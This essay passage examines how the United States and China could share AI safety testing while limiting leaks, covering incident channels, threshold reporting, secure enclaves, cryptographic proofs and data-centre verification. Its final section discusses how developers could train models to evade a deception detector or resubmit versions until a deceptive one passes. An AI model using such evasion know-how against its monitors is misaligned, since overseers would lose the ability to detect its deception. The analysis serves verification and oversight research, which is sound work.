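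He expects each country to learn from the other. American research on testing is ahead for now, but Chinese regulators have four years' experience of writing and enforcing AI rules, including recent strict ones for companion chatbots. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also called for the September talks to find a way to share AI research, which would make them more technical.

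When two governments work in parallel, each keeps its test questions, parameters and elicitation methods to itself. Each still learns which dangers worry the other, and neither can check what the other reports.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms. Yet when the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, nobody could say what counted as an incident. Agreement among scholars evidently doesn't become official policy by itself.

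RAND prefers topics of this kind and suggests several. American and Chinese officials could compare risk management frameworks, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance have each written one. They could discuss "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a particular safeguard if its model reaches a particular capability, or the "red lines" at which a model's behaviour should cause more concern. They could also discuss incident reporting, where the United States might learn more than it taught. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing whether to have it.

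This blocks the leak of technical methods almost completely. It doesn't prevent bolder use, as RAND admits.

An incident channel would carry more sensitive information than a framework does, because a notice concerns a real event. Proposals reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest how to limit what is shared. Paul Triolo thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks and wants both leaders to be told quickly of any incident involving nuclear command systems.

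A reporting threshold based on harm would reveal less about the model's capabilities than one based on what the model did. To help the hospital, the other government needs to know which network the agent entered, when, and how to shut it out. It doesn't need the agent's transcript, which would show how the model got in. Some disclosure is unavoidable, since the hospital's technicians will study the attack. Neither government has announced using the channel.

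### What Chinese writers would share

Chinese proposals, at least as stated, draw the line in much the same place as RAND does. Just after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed that the two countries build a common language of AI risk. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. *China Proposes a "Common Language of Risk" to the US*, a Korean news report by Choi, relays his argument from the South China Morning Post. Liu argued that neither country would need to adopt the other's industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters, but that governments, companies and researchers on both sides need to mean the same thing by their terms. He wants them to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour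 counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training.

Liu disagrees with RAND about red lines. He thinks the technology changes too fast for anyone to fix a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, and would rather adjust the response as the risk changes. That is sensible as engineering, but it would make an agreement harder to check, because neither side could point to a line the other had crossed.

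Liu also wants more from the United States than a shared vocabulary. He says American companies should take the lead in disclosing information about risk, since most of the strongest American models are closed, and that a handful of leading firms should not settle how the world governs AI. He wants mature and widely applicable safety techniques to become public goods. His point about closed models is fair, since American officials can examine China's open ones. But disclosure by American companies would close a knowledge gap that favours Washington, as Liu presumably knows. What counts as a safety technique is also in dispute. Preference training would have fitted his description, but it made models much more useful as well.

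Chinese academics have made related arguments but demand less. Xiao Qian (2026), in *China and the United States Should Jointly Advance AI Safety*, accepts that talks will not end strategic competition, but hopes they can build technical confidence and keep the competition from causing a crisis. This is close to Sheehan's aim. Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University, in *Beyond Dualism*, objects to sorting relations into competition and cooperation. He instead uses how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it to define four kinds of relation: control, joint development, race and cautious isolation. He adds that parties who judge the same risk differently will also differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the safeguards they adopt. If so, the two states might need a shared vocabulary of risk before almost anything else.

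It is unclear how far such views guide Chinese policy. On 16 November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and it did not call for slowing down.

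### Open models, delay and go-betweens

The simplest way for the two sides to do technical work together is to test a model that anyone can download. Each team runs the same published model on its own computers, keeps its tests private, and shares the results. Testers don't need access to a developer's servers, so the developer can't read their questions and they don't see unreleased products. The international network of safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 this way, though China did not take part.

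The results would still show how good each team's methods are, and they would help the model's developer by identifying faults it would otherwise have to find itself. Testing an older model would help the developer less, because it will have moved on to newer ones, but the findings would also be less relevant to the closed models that worry both governments most.

Delay is another way to hold something back. A laboratory might use a new method privately for some months before publishing it, which pays off if the rival would find the valuable part on its own in the meantime. Take the invented numbers used earlier, with a gain of 1 for each month that the rival has the safety part early (12 months at most) and a loss of 2 for each month that it has the performance part early (3 at most). If the leader waits D months, where D is at most 3, sharing is worth

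(12 − D) × 1 − (3 − D) × 2 = 6 + D

Sharing at once is worth 6 to the leader, and waiting three months raises that to 9. By then there is no performance secret left to protect, and each further month of waiting lowers the value by 1. The calculation needs an estimate of how soon the rival would succeed, which no laboratory has. If the method fixes a danger in models already on sale, waiting also leaves users exposed to that danger.

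Selective publication withholds parts of a method rather than delaying its release. OpenAI withheld parts of the method behind its gpt-oss experiments, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of two OpenAI models. Both decisions seem to have been easy because one company held the secret. Two governments would have to agree on which details mattered, and discussing that could reveal them.

A trusted third party could take the model from one side and the questions from the other, run the test, and give both sides a short report. This would keep the questions from the developer and the model's answers from the foreign tester. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something comparable when it checks whether states have declared all their nuclear material.

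The third party would know everything, though, and both sides' spies would want to get inside it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, used Switzerland's neutrality to sell encryption machines to governments around the world while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. The third party would also need specialists in weapons and hacking, most of whom work for governments that are not neutral. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it has run tests with other institutes and deals with both powers, but no go-between has tested a model for the United States and China.

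### An agreed resolution

The Open Skies Treaty shows how rivals can agree in advance on how much each will see. It limited camera resolution to about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off to check that it carried only certified sensors, or it could supply its own plane. Although the large powers had spy satellites that saw more, the flights were still useful because every member could see the same pictures and knew how they had been taken. The arrangement still depended on politics, and the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

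The closest equivalent to lower resolution for an AI test is reporting less of the result. Both sides enter a test and a threshold, and the only output is whether the model reached the threshold. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a standard cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a bank balance into a sealed program that both have read. The program reports who has more, deletes the figures and stops.

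A pass or fail result can leak more than it seems to if the parties can keep asking about different thresholds. An official who could ask whether a model's whole-number score from 0 to 100 was at least 50, then at least 25 or 75, and so on, would know the exact score after at most seven answers. The parties would therefore have to fix the thresholds and the number of tests beforehand, as the Open Skies members fixed their sensors. They would also reveal less by setting the thresholds far above what either country's models can do. A rival would then learn nothing unexpected from "below", and would see "above" only when the danger is real. With a threshold near the current frontier, each test would reveal which country has reached it.

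Threshold reporting does not prevent cheating, since an owner can make a strong model fail the test. It also withholds details that could have helped people fix the problem. A laboratory told only that its model scored above the threshold will not know whether the model can plan an experiment or merely recite a textbook.

In 2000 an American team at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a device built on this principle. It measured a plutonium weapon component behind a barrier and turned on a green or red light for each agreed property, such as whether the mass exceeded a threshold. No treaty has used it. AI companies already compare their models with thresholds in their own safety frameworks, but they choose the tests and thresholds and judge the results themselves.

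### Testing inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave can do the third party's job without showing anyone the model or the questions. It is a protected area inside a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. The chip also derives a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the list of hashes. Outsiders can then check that they are dealing with a genuine chip running the program they agreed to.

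In the procedure that Trask and colleagues propose, the developer and the tester each check the signed list. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. After both approve the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result, and the two parties shut it down. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other control over it.

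Each side's code may also contain trade secrets, but neither side will want to approve a program it can't read, because the program might leak that side's data. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two blocks of numbers, that can't send anything out of the enclave.

The first trial, in 2024, involved Britain's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They ran GPT-2, a model whose parameters OpenAI had published years earlier, on five biology questions. Bucknall and colleagues cited this trial when they wrote that early trials suggested secure evaluation was possible. It showed that the components worked together, but it involved no commercial secret.

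The second trial, in November 2026, involved real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a private benchmark that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. An American non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), handled the questions, and the test ran on a single Nvidia processor in Google's cloud. Singapore's safety institute then ran the same kind of test with private questions about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues publish no scores from either test, so they show only that such a test can be run.

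They are frank about the gaps in it:

- Google could not rewrite all of the code that runs Gemini using open components, so AVERI could not inspect everything and agreed to go ahead anyway.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code to confirm the hash, because the build uses private keys.
- Google's own service signs and checks the report that is supposed to prove that Google's cloud is not cheating.

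AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers and judged them. This kept the questions hidden from Google, but AVERI still saw what Gemini could do. A rival in AVERI's place could keep the answers, though it would have far fewer than Chinese companies allegedly collect from ordinary accounts.

The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chipmaker will not conspire against the user. AVERI could reasonably accept that. A Chinese institute would have to trust Google, Intel and Nvidia, which are subject to American law, and an American laboratory would have the same problem with Chinese chips in a Chinese cloud. Inspecting the chips would not solve this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to detect tampering during a chip's design or manufacture. The survey found that no single technique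 gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent, and nobody can patch such a flaw after the chip is in use.

An enclave also can't show by itself that the model inside is the one the company will release. Devices added to AI chips could prove this, and could show that a developer ran agreed tests at regular intervals during training, but they are still only a proposal (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

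Sealing the answers as well as the questions would block more leaks but make the test somewhat weaker. Evaluators who see only a final score can't read a model's attempts and adjust their prompts, as the o1 testers did, so they will more often miss a skill that the model has. This is the same trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets that Coe and Vaynman describe. According to Trask and colleagues, the extra computing is no longer the main obstacle, since the encryption adds less than 5%. Legal work and code reviews take up the time, even though the two institutions in this trial were on friendly terms.

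### Proofs and fingerprints

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it. A developer could prove that certain answers came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. Exact proofs are far too slow for a full test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that one system needed 803 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-13B, a modest model by today's standards. In ordinary use, the same graphics processor produced 668 tokens a second, which is roughly 500,000 times as fast.

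*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking less. The method relies on the finding that two models whose answers differ enough must also differ in their internal activations, so a few checks at random points in the calculation will usually expose a substituted model. It establishes only approximate correctness, so a patient state might look for a way to cheat in the unchecked steps. The method resisted the natural attacks the researchers tried, but an intelligence service might use others.

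Most of the verification work from 2025 and 2026 deals with a different question, whether a state is using its data centres as it says. That matters only if the two governments agree to limit AI development, which they have not done. Still, this work addresses the worry that inspectors would see too much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts with physical inspection. Inspectors count the chips and set aside data centres too small for a large training run, though the paper warns that developers may learn to combine many small centres. At the larger ones, inspectors could re-run some of the operator's declared work and compare the results, which requires the operator's data.

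Cankaya and colleagues describe a way to keep that data from the inspectors. Devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of everything that passes. The inspecting state would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, where computers check that it fits the declared work and nobody reads it. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random checks catch at least one of them with probability

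1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks are enough for a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much traffic there is.

Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A glass splitter on the optical fibre gives a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors to the operator, who can confirm that they receive only hashes. Another part of the device rewrites the timing and spare fields of outgoing messages, where an operator might hide information.

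This design exists only on paper, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The plan assumes that inspectors watch the building for hidden cables, and it leaves the problem of undeclared data centres to others. It also depends on re-running AI calculations that don't always give exactly the same answer twice. It would greatly reduce what an inspector learns from the data, but the rival state would still have someone guarding the building.

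### One method, taken through the designs

Suppose American researchers have a good method for detecting deception in a model and want Chinese laboratories to use it. The method might be a probe trained on a model's activations while the model tells the truth and while it lies. The researchers could share the training procedure, the labelled examples or the finished probe. The probe would be of little use, because activations differ between models and it would fit only the model it was trained on. The examples are more useful, but if the researchers' best private model wrote them, they would show how good that model is. An older open model could write them instead.

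| Design | What the Chinese side gets | What still leaks or goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | The news that American laboratories test for deception, and broadly how | Very little leaks, but a weak laboratory may build a weak detector |
| Frameworks and incident reports | An agreed definition of deception, and notice of serious cases | Each case reveals something about the model involved |
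| Joint research on an open model | The recipe, the examples and the results | Developers can train models to avoid the detector |
| Selective publication | The recipe and half of the examples | Developers can still train against the half they have |
| Third party | A report on their own model | The third party sees the detector and the model |
| Threshold reporting | "Detected" or "not detected" | Repeated tests help a developer get past the detector |
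| Secure enclave | The same one-word answer, with the detector sealed inside | The same, and both sides must trust the chipmaker |

Capability transfer is a small risk in every row. A detector for lying does little to make a model better at mathematics or hacking, although engineers could use it for debugging. The persistent danger is that a laboratory that knows how to build the detector can train its model to evade it.

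Sealing the detector in an enclave stops this kind of training, because the laboratory never sees the alarm from the inside. It can still submit one version of its model after another. Suppose the detector catches a deceptive model 90% of the time, and that the laboratory's versions differ enough for each test to be independent. The chance that at least one of n deceptive versions gets through is

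1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that at least one deceptive version passes is 10% for one version, 41% for five and 65% for ten. A laboratory that released whichever version passed would then have a deceptive model certified as honest, even if nobody had set out to cheat. The agreement would have to limit the number of submissions, and the American side would have to keep some examples out of every test, much as AILuminate's owners keep a reserve of questions.

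Even a perfect detector would leave one leak that none of these designs blocks. A Chinese or American commander with good reason to believe a model was honest might connect it to systems he would otherwise have kept it away from.
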